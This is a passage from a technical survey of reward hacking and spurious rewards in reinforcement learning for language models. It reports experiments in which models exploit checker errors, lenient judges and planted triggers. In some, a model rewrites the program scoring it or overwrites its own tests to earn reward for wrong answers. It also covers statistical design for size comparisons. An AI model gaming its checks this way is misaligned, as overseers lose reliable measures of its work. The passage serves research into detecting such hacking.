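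The share of false positives (wrong programs that pass the tests) didn't grow in any of the three families. However, the longer, 800-step Llama runs had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four percentage points. The original models already made the same mistakes. For 9 of 11 persistent errors, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the original model's false positives as among the trained model's. Training seems to have rewarded existing bugs without teaching the models to look for weak tests.

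The planted triggers spread because the same habit earned rewards on every problem, whereas each gap in the MBPP tests rewards a different bug. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) gives more direct evidence for this explanation. Exploitation increased when more prompts shared the same error, and this effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. The learning rate also affected whether exploitation grew or shrank overall.

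These results may not hold for larger models. The models in the MBPP experiments had at most 1.5B parameters, and they may have been too weak to learn to tell which inputs a test suite was likely to miss. A model with that ability could use the same strategy on many tasks to earn reward for wrong programs.

### Which models exploit errors

Some models are unaffected by an error in the checker because they never produce the text that triggers it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" in the arithmetic experiments, so it learned as if the checker were perfect. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which is almost the same size, collapsed. The 1.5B model's small size did not protect it from other errors. With "Certainly" as the trigger, its accuracy levelled off well below the 1.7B model's, and it collapsed under most of the rules that accepted approximate answers.

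The ETH team repeated the main experiments on the much larger OLMo3-32B and found the same pattern as in OLMo3-7B, including collapse with "python". This comparison is unusually good because both models belong to the same family and were trained with the same errors. However, the 32B model trained for half as many steps, so the results show only that the type of outcome was the same, not whether the larger model lost more or less accuracy.

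Small models can also exploit errors in learned judges and in the programs that score them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Agrawal, Liu and Huang with a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution. When its scores served as the reward for whole answers, a 1.5B model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.11% to 31.16%. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi survey, Phi-4-mini could change the program that evaluated it. Its early attempts to exploit this failed and became less common before it found one that worked. It eventually exploited the program in 99.9% of its answers and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Exploitation took hold most readily when honest rewards were scarce, which fits the idea that more capable models need it less.

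Models with 4B parameters can exploit a checker that merely accepts too many answers. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), the models had to give reasons for decisions made by a policy written as code, so a program could determine exactly which reasons were relevant. Training with an overly lenient checker led to a lower true reward than training with exact rewards in every replication run.

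Model family can matter more than size. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Khalifa and colleagues in which models could overwrite their own tests. Two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers also fine-tuned six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained the exploit. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began exploiting the tests within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B and the other three did so rarely or never, although some of the Qwen models were similar in size.

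Llama-3.1-8B resisted the exploit but was the model that collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiment with random errors, so resisting an exploit and tolerating noise appear to be different abilities. It may have resisted partly because it learned less of everything from reinforcement learning.

Short experiments can make a model look less likely to exploit a flawed reward than it is. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A run of 200 or 300 steps could end before a model starts to exploit a bias.

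The judge's ability matters as well as the model's. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two judges that scored medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. On a sample of answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of stronger judges 76% to 82% of the time, and the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed 92% of the time. During training with the weaker judge, the reward rose sharply, but the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. With the stronger judge, the reward and the panel's score rose together. On the medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger judge, but Gupta and Joshi report that it grew from 39% to 65% with the weaker one.

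A comparison of model sizes therefore also depends on the judge that checks the answers. If the judge stays the same while the trained model gets larger, the larger model may exploit more of the judge's errors because it is more capable than the judge. Using a stronger judge for the larger model could hide this difference between sizes.

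## Separating the effect of size from the variation between runs

Two models of different sizes can finish several points apart by chance, even if they belong to the same family and train on the same problems with the same checker. For example, when Plesner and colleagues compared a 4B and an 8B model, the ranking reversed after they added more seeds for the 8B model. Before attributing a difference to size, an experimenter needs to know how much results vary when only the random draws change.

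### Where the variation comes from

One source of variation is the training seed. In *WinDOM* (2026), a study of small models that locate items on a screen, three GRPO runs started from the same weights and differed only in seed. The tests used no random sampling, so any difference had to come from training. Accuracy on the main test differed by 0.9 points between the worst and best runs.

Random rewards also add variation between runs. If they happen to favor a useful behavior early in training, the model produces that behavior more often in later batches, so a small chance difference can grow as training continues.

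A trained model's score also varies from one run of a test to the next. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each without training them further. They describe standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but those in their main results table are mostly smaller, at about 2 to 9 points on the AIME and under 2 points on MATH-500. They recommend at least ten test runs on small benchmarks.

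Finally, a benchmark contains only a small sample of the problems it could have contained. For a model that solves a share p of n problems, with one attempt at each, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a measured accuracy p on n problems is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is about 2 percentage points for 500 problems at 70% accuracy and about 8 points for 30 problems at 30%. The formula accounts for both the choice of problems and the randomness in the model's answers.

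Hochlehnert and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on the 2024 AIME let us roughly separate the error due to the choice of problems from the variation between repeated tests. The model averaged 28.7%, for which the formula gives a standard error of 8.3 points. Repeated tests had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, which leaves about 6.7 for the choice of problems, because the squares of the two errors add up to the square of the total. Averaging ten tests would reduce the 4.8 to 1.5 but leave the 6.7 unchanged. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that repeated runs on the same problems can't reveal the error due to the choice of problems, even if each run retrains the model.

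The choice of problems matters less when two models are tested on the same set, because the set is equally hard for both to the extent that it contains the same hard problems. Wang calculates that a difference between two models on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, normally has to reach 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over many answers lowers this threshold to 2 to 4 points.

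Hochlehnert and colleagues found that one model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME changed by up to 8 points between computing clusters, so researchers should test models of all sizes on the same hardware and software.

### How much training runs differ

Three papers that repeated ordinary GRPO training with three seeds found little variation in the average over several benchmarks. The standard deviation was 0.4 points in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), about 0.5 for both a 1.5B and a 7B model in *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), and 0.7 for a 3B and 0.5 for a 7B model in *QLPO* (2026). Scores on a single benchmark can vary more. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, accuracy on the 2024 AIME ranged from 24.2% to 26.5%, while accuracy on MATH-500 stayed between 87.1% and 87.7%.

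Results vary far more in other set-ups. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a range of 7.7 points across three seeds of one fine-tuning recipe for a 35B model, which is larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe in the same paper. Mao and colleagues ran training with correct rewards four times from the checkpoint at the end of OLMo-2's pretraining, and final accuracy ranged from 61.5% to 90.5%. Wrong rewards can increase the variation further. In Plesner and colleagues' runs, the standard deviation between seeds was about 1 point with correct rewards and 34 points when the rewards were reversed in half the groups. An estimate of variation from runs with correct rewards therefore doesn't apply to runs with wrong rewards.

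Three runs also give a very poor estimate of the standard deviation. If the sample standard deviation is 0.5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true value is about 0.3 to 3.1 points.

The variation between runs may depend on model size. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models on programming problems with three seeds per setting and reported standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7B and at most 0.5 at 32B. If small models generally vary more, experiments with few runs will produce surprisingly good and bad results more often for small models, even if size has no effect on the average.

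### A difference between two differences

The question about size is whether a wrong reward costs a model more accuracy at one size than at another. Statisticians call this an interaction between size and reward. Suppose an experiment gives these results:

| Model | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Loss in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 60% | 52% | 8 |
| Large | 80% | 75% | 5 |

The interaction is 3 points, the difference between the two losses.

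Testing each size separately can be misleading. If each loss has a standard error of 3 points, the small model's loss is statistically significant and the large model's isn't. But the difference between the losses is 3 points with a standard error of 4.2, so it could easily be chance, and the separate tests don't show that only the small model gets worse.

The answer can also depend on the scale used to measure the loss. The small model lost more percentage points, but its error rate rose by a fifth, from 40% to 48%, while the large model's rose by a quarter, from 20% to 25%. On the log-odds scale, which statisticians often use for percentages, the losses are almost equal, at 0.33 and 0.29. An experimenter who chooses the scale after seeing the data could therefore report that the small model was harmed more, that the large one was, or that size made hardly any difference.

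### How many runs it takes

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book on reinforcement learning with small budgets, gives the usual formula for the number of runs per reward when comparing two rewards at one size:

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. The two z terms are 1.96, for a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). If σ and Δ are both 5 points, the result is 15.7, which rounds up to 16 runs per reward, or 32 in total.

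An interaction involves four averages instead of two, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. Detecting a 5-point difference between the losses at two sizes therefore takes 32 runs in each of four cells (two sizes, each with two rewards), or 128 runs. Plesner and colleagues' runs each took about 64 processor-hours on Nvidia H100s. At that rate, 128 runs would take about 8,200 processor-hours.

The next table shows how quickly the number of runs per cell grows:

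| Standard deviation between runs | To detect 5 points | To detect 3 points | To detect 2 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 points | 6 | 14 | 32 |
| 5 points | 32 | 88 | 197 |
| 10 points | 126 | 349 | 785 |

The smallest entries are too low because the formula treats the standard deviation as known. Still, the table shows that a small experiment can be enough if runs vary as little as they did in the papers on ordinary GRPO. With a standard deviation of 5 points, three runs per cell give 80% power only for interactions of at least 16 points.

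A reward whose results vary more between runs should get more runs. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 point with correct rewards and 10 points with coin-flip rewards. Detecting a 5-point interaction would take 256 runs if they were split equally among the four cells, with 64 in each, but only 152 with 7 runs in each correct-reward cell and 69 in each coin-flip cell.

These calculations do not account for the choice of test problems, so the 80% power applies only to conclusions about one particular test. Miller gives an example in which two models' success rates on individual problems have a correlation of 0.5. If the correlation were the same between models trained with the two rewards at each size, using a test of 500 problems would reduce the power of the 128-run experiment to about 44% for conclusions about problems in general. Using 5,000 problems would raise it to about 75%. The loss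 of power is probably smaller than this, because the success rates of two versions of one model should be more strongly correlated.

### Pairing the runs

An experimenter can give the correct-reward run and the random-reward run the same seed, so that both start with the same problems and the same sampled answers. If the final scores of the paired runs have correlation r, the number of runs needed is multiplied by 1 − r. In the example with 32 runs per cell, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the number to 16, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 7.

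Pairing removed most of the variation between runs in *The Illusion of Diversity*, which compares GRPO with a new method. Across three paired seeds at 1.5B, the new method led by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. The standard deviation of those leads is 0.17, whereas the spread of each method's scores would give 0.76 if the runs were unrelated.

*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) also compares its new method with GRPO on three shared seeds, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and AIME problems, but the results are less encouraging. The new method's lead at pass@256 was fairly steady, at 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points. At pass@1, the difference was −0.1, +1.0 and −0.5 points, which is slightly more variable than it would have been between unrelated runs.

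Paired runs diverge as training continues because the two models sample different answers after the first update. Correct and coin-flip rewards also update the model differently from the start, so the correlation between the paired runs' results may be low. A pilot experiment could measure this correlation before the experimenter chooses the number of runs.

Reducing the variation between runs can lower the number of runs needed even more, since that number depends on the square of the standard deviation. Verma found that the standard deviation was about a third as large when the model's weights were stored in a 4-bit format, which cut the number of runs needed for one comparison from 56 to about 7. However, results obtained this way apply to training with 4-bit weights, which may respond differently to wrong rewards.

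### When runs either succeed or fail

The formula works best when results cluster around their average, but training with coin-flip rewards can split the runs into two separate groups, as it did at Mao and colleagues' early mid-training checkpoint.

Suppose two models both gain 5 points on average from random rewards. One gains 5 points in every run. The other gains 50 points in one run out of ten and nothing in the rest. An experiment with three runs of the second model has a 73% chance of showing no gain at all, and otherwise shows an average gain of about 17 points or more. The second model will therefore look either much less or much more responsive than the first. Even with 16 runs, there is a 19% chance that none will show a gain.

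It is more informative to report how often runs succeed and how much the successful ones gain, with a threshold for success fixed in advance. Even then, an experimenter needs about 39 runs in each group to distinguish a success rate of 50% from one of 20% with 80% power.

### Why the best run improves with more runs

The best of several runs tends to score higher the more runs there are, because each run is another chance of a lucky result. If F(x) is the probability that one run scores at most x, the probability that the best of n runs scores at most x is F(x)ⁿ, which shrinks as n grows. The table gives two examples:

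| Number of runs | Expected lead of the best run over the true average, with a standard deviation of 5 points | Chance of at least one success, if one run in ten succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 points | 10% |
| 3 | 4.2 points | 27% |
| 8 | 7.1 points | 57% |
| 16 | 8.8 points | 81% |
| 32 | 10.3 points | 97% |

If one size has eight runs and another has three, the best of the eight will be about 3 points higher on average than the best of the three, even if size has no effect. Using the same number of runs for each size doesn't entirely remove the problem, because the size whose runs vary more will still tend to have the higher best run.

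Using the best evaluation from each run causes the same bias. When Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with correct rewards, the score averaged 0.900 at each run's best evaluation and 0.884 at its last. Some of that gap may be a real decline late in training, but a fair comparison should still use the same training step for every run, chosen in advance.

### A full design

An experiment that isolates the effect of size has to rule out many other explanations. In the next table, an arm is a set of runs that receive the same reward:

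| Element | Rival explanation it removes | On a small budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model family with matched pretraining | The models learned from different text | Keep |
| At least four sizes | One of the models is unusual | Use two sizes, far apart |
| Correct-reward arm | Larger models learn more from any training | Keep |
| Random-reward arm | Partly correct labels taught the model something | Keep |
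| Format-only arm | Some sizes mainly needed to learn the answer format | Replace with a strict and a lenient scorer |
| No-training arm | A poor prompt lowered the starting score at some sizes | Keep, since it needs no training |
| Learning rate tuned for each size | One rate suits some sizes better than others | Try only three rates |
| Problems matched for base accuracy | Larger models start with more right answers | Keep, since it needs only sampling |
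| Shared reward draws | One size had luckier coin flips | Keep, since it is free |
| Cached rollouts swapped between sizes | The answers differed, not the way the models learn | Drop |
| Fresh test problems | Larger models remember more of the benchmark | Keep |
| Preregistered analysis | The experimenter chose a favourable run, score or scale | Keep, since it is free |

Matched pretraining excludes families whose smaller members trained on a larger model's answers, such as DeepSeek's distilled models.

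If each of the four sizes is twice the previous one and the standard deviation is assumed to be 5 points, detecting a steady 5-point change from the smallest to the largest takes 29 runs per cell. That is only slightly fewer than the 32 needed with just the smallest and largest sizes. The middle sizes mainly help show whether the change is steady or one model departs from the pattern.

With three arms to train, 29 runs in each of 12 cells makes 348 runs. Pairing with a correlation of 0.5 would reduce this to 180 runs, or about 11,500 processor-hours at Plesner and colleagues' rate. The actual processor-hours depend on the model sizes, since larger models take more computation to train.

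Each size usually has only one pretrained model, so more fine-tuning runs can't separate the effect of size from chance differences in pretraining. If the 4B model happened to develop an unusual behavior during pretraining, all its fine-tuning runs will start with that behavior. Ruling this out requires several pretraining runs at each size or, more realistically, repeating the experiment in a second model family.

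The untrained models need the same prompts, length limits and number of attempts as the trained ones. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) retested published models under matched conditions and found that scores on the 2024 AIME differed from the published ones by 7.9 points for a 1.5B model and 6.1 points for a 7B model.

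Evaluations should record missing answers separately from wrong ones, because a change in how often a model answers can hide a change in how much it knows. In a test of factual knowledge by Tu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave no readable answer to 1,136 questions, compared with 103 for a 14B model trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning. On the questions both answered, the reasoning model was slightly less accurate, at 10.0% against 12.5%.

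At each model size, the learning rate should be tuned with correct rewards, using problems in neither the main training set nor the final test. Every arm at that size then uses the same rate. Tuning it on the final accuracy of coin-flip runs would amount to choosing the luckiest run. Since coin-flip training may respond differently to the learning rate, a few extra runs at higher and lower rates would show whether the conclusion depends on the rate chosen.

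### Matching problems and swapping answers

To match base accuracy across sizes, the experimenter samples many answers from each model to each candidate problem, then chooses a separate training set for each size. The whole spread of success rates should match, not just the average. The experimenter must also sample again after choosing the sets, because a problem solved in 8 of 16 attempts may have a true success rate well above or below 50%. The chosen sets may therefore match less closely than they seem to.

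A drawback of matching is that the larger models train on harder problems, so the design should also include a common training set. Results on the common set show the overall effect of using a larger model, and results on the matched sets show how much of that effect remains when base accuracy is equal. If the interaction appears only on the common set, base accuracy is the likely cause.

When rewards are coin flips, a fixed table can set the reward for each position in each group at each step. Models of every size then have the same number of rewarded answers in corresponding groups. This removes only part of the random variation, because the answers that receive those rewards still differ.

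Mao and colleagues compared two checkpoints of one 7B model by swapping cached rollouts, and the same method could compare two model sizes. Both models would train on the small model's answers and, in separate runs, on the large model's. If the outcome depends mainly on which model wrote the answers, the answers explain the difference between sizes. If it depends mainly on which model learned from them, the two sizes respond differently to the same training.

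The method doesn't transfer perfectly to models of different sizes. Models of different dimensions can't start with identical added weights, as the two checkpoints did. A small model may assign very low probability to a large model's answers, which can make the updates unstable. Because the cached answers stay the same throughout training, the test leaves out how a model's changing answers affect its later rewards. For these reasons, this test is the easiest part to drop.

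Fresh test problems can come from a recent competition or from a program that generates them. Competitions rarely supply enough, since Miller suggests using at least 1,000 problems to detect differences of about 3 points. A program can generate plenty, but problems built from one template resemble each other and provide less information than the same number of unrelated problems. In one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that treating the questions as unrelated made the standard error three times too small.

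### The statistical model

A single model can use all the runs together. Let y be the final accuracy of a run with model size s, reward r and seed k:

$$y_{srk} = \mu_s + \beta_r + \gamma_r \log_2\frac{N_s}{N_0} + u_k + v_{sk} + \varepsilon_{srk}$$

Here, $\mu_s$ is the average accuracy with correct rewards at size $s$, $N_s$ is the number of parameters at that size, and $N_0$ is the number in the smallest model. The coefficient $\beta_r$ is the effect of reward $r$ in the smallest model, relative to correct rewards, and $\gamma_r$ is the change in that effect each time the model doubles in size. Both are zero for correct rewards by definition. The term $u_k$ is the variation shared by all runs with seed $k$, and $v_{sk}$ is the variation shared only by runs with that seed at size $s$. The last term is the remaining variation, and its variance should be allowed to differ between sizes and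 rewards.

The main question is whether $\gamma$ for random rewards differs from zero. If $\beta$ is −8 and $\gamma$ is +1, for example, random rewards lower accuracy by 8 points in the smallest model and by 5 points in a model eight times as large. If the format-only arm has a similar $\gamma$, models of different sizes may differ mainly in how much they gain from learning to present their answers. For runs that either succeed or fail, the same terms can predict the probability of success instead of accuracy.

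Before the main runs begin, the experimenter should publish this model along with the number of runs, the training step to evaluate, the scale and the threshold for success. The plan also needs a rule for crashed runs, because leaving them out would make whichever size crashes more often look better than it is.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that size has no effect. To support that conclusion, researchers have to specify in their plan the largest interaction that would be too small to matter, as the preregistered study of MBPP tests did for lenient rewards. With a limit of 5 points and a standard deviation of 5, supporting it takes about 35 runs per cell if the true interaction is zero.

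*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds two checks from a related kind of experiment. One compares two samples from the same model, so any difference the analysis finds is a false alarm. The other introduces a known effect to confirm that the analysis detects it. Here, the experimenter could compare two batches of correct-reward runs and add a few runs with inverted rewards, which should do obvious harm. These checks seem worthwhile because the same paper cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

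### The smallest useful experiment

With the options in the table that use less compute, the experiment needs two sizes, correct and random rewards, and 16 paired seeds, for a total of 64 training runs plus those for tuning the learning rate. If the standard deviation is 5 points, it can detect a 5-point interaction when the correlation between paired runs is 0.5, and a 7-point interaction when the correlation is zero. A pilot with four pairs at each size would give a rough first estimate of the standard deviation and the correlation. Short tasks such as generated arithmetic reduce the compute needed for each run, which is a better way to save compute than using fewer seeds.

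## Whether there is a scaling pattern

An experiment with two model sizes can show that a wrong reward lowers one model's accuracy more than the other's. A scaling pattern would be a more general relation between parameter count and the effect of a particular spurious reward, such as "each doubling in size reduces the accuracy lost to random rewards by one point". It would have to hold across the sizes of one model family, appear in other families, and predict the result for a size not used to fit it.

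Establishing a scaling pattern requires more than two model sizes, because a straight line fits any two points. It also requires more than one model family, because a developer may have trained its small models differently from its large ones. A good fit isn't enough, since a curve with enough adjustable coefficients will match any results used to fit it. The pattern must also be stated for a specific type of reward, because coin-flip rewards and rewards with exploitable errors could easily have opposite trends.

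### Earlier results on size and flawed rewards

In 2022, before RLVR existed, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt reported that more capable agents exploited misspecified rewards more. That is a reason to expect larger language models to exploit a faulty checker more, but size is only a rough guide to capability. For example, DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model outscores a 7B model.

Also in 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted curves showing how over-optimization of a learned reward model changes with model size. Over-optimization happens when further training raises the reward but lowers the quality that the reward is supposed to measure. The curves mainly show the effect of the reward model's size, not the size of the model being trained.

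*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) varies the size of both the trained model and the judge. The judges are language models that either give a verdict directly or reason first, and the trained models are rated by Elo, a scale of relative strength. With a direct 4B judge, a 4B model averaged 1467 over its five best results. Increasing the trained model to 8B raised this to 1645, while increasing the judge to 14B instead raised it to 1630. Among judges that reason first, however, the 14B judge produced a weaker model (1437) than the 8B judge did (1488).

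A log-linear formula based on the two sizes and the type of judge accounts for 95.2% of the variation in final quality across 16 configurations. The formula was fitted to those same 16 results, so the percentage doesn't show how well it would predict new ones. A larger model may also finish with higher quality simply because it was better to begin with, so the formula doesn't show how much the judge's errors reduce quality at each size.

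### One family at four sizes

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models, which accept images, at 2B, 4B, 8B and 32B parameters. Given an image and a question, the models had to answer if the question was harmless and refuse if it was risky. One reward scored only the response's structure and strongly favoured refusals. A better reward also scored keywords from a reference answer, and another added keywords for objects in the image.

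A 235B model from the same family judged how often the trained models exploited the reward. The last column below extends the trend from the three smaller models to 32B, using a straight line for the log-odds of exploitation against the logarithm of size:

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B | 32B, predicted from the smaller sizes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structure only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% | 7.4% |
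| With keywords from the answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% | 7.3% |
| With keywords for the image too | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% | 9.8% |

Within this model family, exploitation falls with size under all three rewards. But the predictions for exploitation at 32B are all too low, because most of the decrease happens by 8B. Under the structure-only reward, exploitation fell by only 0.8 points from 8B to 32B. A curve that levels off would fit better, but fitting one would require data from nearly all four sizes, leaving little to test it with.

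These percentages also don't isolate the effect of the reward, since no model trained on fully correct rewards. Yao and colleagues do compare each trained model with its starting version, on a ten-point quality scale. The structure-only reward lowered average quality by 0.98 points in the smallest model and 0.64 in the largest. With keywords from the answer, average quality rose in every model, by 0.21, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.22 points in order of increasing size, with no trend across sizes.

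A more extreme reward gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and −1 for anything else. With this reward, the effect of size depended on the algorithm. Under DAPO, exploitation fell from 67.2% at 2B to 48.5% at 4B and 45.5% at 8B. It stayed between 48% and 53% under GRPO, and between 67% and 68% under RLOO. The main results don't include the variation between training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

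### Random errors in Qwen3

El Mansouri and colleagues found the opposite direction with random errors. They trained three models on the MATH benchmark with known error rates:

| Model | Correct rewards | 10% false positives, 20% false negatives | 30% false positives, 40% false negatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |

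With the higher error rates, Qwen3-4B lost 27.4 points and Qwen3-1.7B lost 14.7, and the larger model finished more than 9 points below the smaller one. Base accuracy doesn't explain this in the usual way, because these runs used Dr. GRPO, where random errors weaken the average update equally regardless of accuracy.

The Llama model lost almost no accuracy, although it is close in size to Qwen3-4B and reached nearly the same accuracy with correct rewards. It scored higher with more reward errors than with fewer. Either training changed this model very little, so there was little gain to lose, or results vary by a point or two between runs.

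Gupta and Joshi list this study among those whose central results come from a single seed or a single pairing of model and judge. They also note that it used no ratio clipping in training. In a short test, restoring clipping raised accuracy under noisy rewards by about 6 points, so unstable training may have caused part of the losses. El Mansouri and colleagues also tested Qwen3-0.6B, but on the easier GSM8K problems, where it lost 12.1 points at the higher error rates. Because the benchmark differs, this model can't be used as a third size in the comparison.

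### Four rewards for a travel-planning agent

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models of 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters to plan trips by searching for flights, hotels and restaurants. A plan succeeds only if it follows common sense (for example, no repeated restaurants) and meets the user's constraints, such as a budget.

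The four rewards all come from the same checks, so none of them is spurious. They differ in how much credit they give to a partly valid plan. The table shows success rates on 1,000 test tasks:

| Reward | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (before reinforcement learning) | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Dense, with credit for each constraint met | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Semi-sparse, with credit for meeting all constraints of one type | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
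| Sparse, with credit only for a successful plan | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Staged, changing from dense to sparse during training | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

The staged reward worked best for the two smaller models and worst for the largest. Wu, Sun and colleagues conclude that small models need staged guidance, while the 7B model has the capacity to use dense feedback directly. They also conclude that capacity remains a primary bottleneck for such tasks.

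The table of results gives one score for each model and reward, with no spread between seeds, so no repeated runs support this claim. At 1.5B, the staged reward leads the dense one by 1.8 points, which is well within the error from the choice of test tasks alone. At 7B it trails by 5.8 points, so its advantage changes by 7.6 points between the smallest and largest models. This change combines four single runs, so its standard error is twice the standard deviation between runs. Even ignoring the error from the choice of test tasks, the change would be statistically significant only if that standard deviation were below about 1.9 points, which is true of only some training set-ups.

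Even a real difference might not come from capacity. After fine-tuning on example plans, the 7B model succeeded almost three times as often as the 1.5B model, so it received the reward for a complete plan much more often from the start. In the comparison of algorithms, where methods with extra exploration helped at 1.5B but not at 7B, the type of reward changed with model size. Those runs used the semi-sparse reward for the two smaller models and the dense reward for the largest.

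Results on other tasks weakly suggest that a badly chosen reward may harm larger models more. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, models trained with the dense reward scored lower on average than those trained with the semi-sparse one, by 1.3 points at 1.5B, 2.6 at 3B and 6.2 at 7B. These results also come from single runs.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three rewards with three seeds each, but at only one model size, Qwen3.5-0.8B. It finds that rewarding only exact matches works worst. If the rewards were equally good, a particular one would have a (1/3)³, or 3.7%, chance of coming last with all three seeds, which is the paper's main p-value. The chance that any one of the three would do so is 11%. The paper leaves open whether the ranking would persist or reverse at 2B or above. In the travel-planning runs, the similar all-or-nothing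 reward came second of four at 1.5B, so the ranking may not carry over even to another small model.

### The size comparisons together

The next table collects the comparisons between sizes. A dash means that the main results come without a number of training seeds.

| Study | Models | Reward | Seeds | Effect of larger size | Main confound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 7B | Coin flips | – | More gain | Base accuracy |
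| Shao and colleagues | Llama Instruct, 3B and 8B | Coin flips | – | Little gain at either size | Different Llama releases |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | Coin flips | 6 | More gain | Clipping only at 1.5B |
| Mao and colleagues | SmolLM2 1.7B and OLMo-2 7B | Coin flips | 8 | More gain | Family and pretraining stage |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7B and 4B | Random errors | – | More loss | Training without clipping |
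| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3, 4B and 8B | 40% of groups reversed | Unequal | Unclear | More seeds at 8B |
| Cai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | Language-model judge | 5, perhaps only for testing | More loss | Judge's error rates may differ |
| Zhu and Kang | Five models, 32B to 685B | Faulty SQL examples | – | No readable trend | Four families |
| *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* | OLMo3, 7B and 32B | Planted triggers | – | Same type of outcome | Half as many steps at 32B |
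| Yao and colleagues | Qwen3-VL, 2B to 32B | Structure only | – | Less exploitation | No correct-reward runs |
| Yao and colleagues | Qwen3-VL, 2B to 8B | One exact refusal | – | Depends on the algorithm | No correct-reward runs |
| Wu, Sun and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 7B | Four valid rewards | – | Different best reward | Starting accuracy |
| Clay and colleagues | Qwen2, 1.5B and 7B | Correct, for a film line | – | More gain | Starting probability |
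| Clay and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7B and 8B | Correct, for a film line | – | Less gain | Starting probability |
| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* | 4B and 8B | 4B judge | – | Higher final quality | Starting quality |

None of these comparisons meets all the requirements for a scaling pattern. Only two of the studies use three or more sizes of one model family, and neither reports repeated runs at each size.

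Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure the effect. Most studies in which larger models did better measure the change from the starting model. The two studies that found larger losses in larger models, by El Mansouri and colleagues and by Cai and colleagues, measure how far the model falls short of one trained with more accurate rewards. A model that learns quickly can gain more under a flawed reward and still fall further short of what correct rewards would have achieved. But the choice of measure doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because in Cai and colleagues' runs with the judge, the larger model also gained less from its starting point, 4.4 points compared with 6.7.

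### A predictor that doesn't use size

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) proposes a way to predict how well a model will respond to reinforcement learning. The method is to train the model briefly without an answer key, rewarding each answer that agrees with the majority of the model's answers to that problem.

This reward makes the majority answer more common whether or not it is right. If the majority answer has probability p and the KL penalty has coefficient β, the best possible next model gives that answer with probability

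$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With β = 1, for example, the probability of a majority answer rises from 60% to 80% in one full step. Real updates move only part of the way, but repeated updates push the probability towards 100%. When He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, its most likely answer changed between right and wrong on only three.

Accuracy tends to rise at first and later collapse. The collapse step is the training step at which reward accuracy, the agreement between the majority-vote rewards and the true ones, falls below 1%. He and colleagues measured it for seven models and compared it with each model's gain from ordinary training on correct rewards. The table follows the order of their chart's legend:

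| Model | Collapse step | Gain from correct rewards on AIME 2024, in points | Pass@256 minus pass@1, in points |
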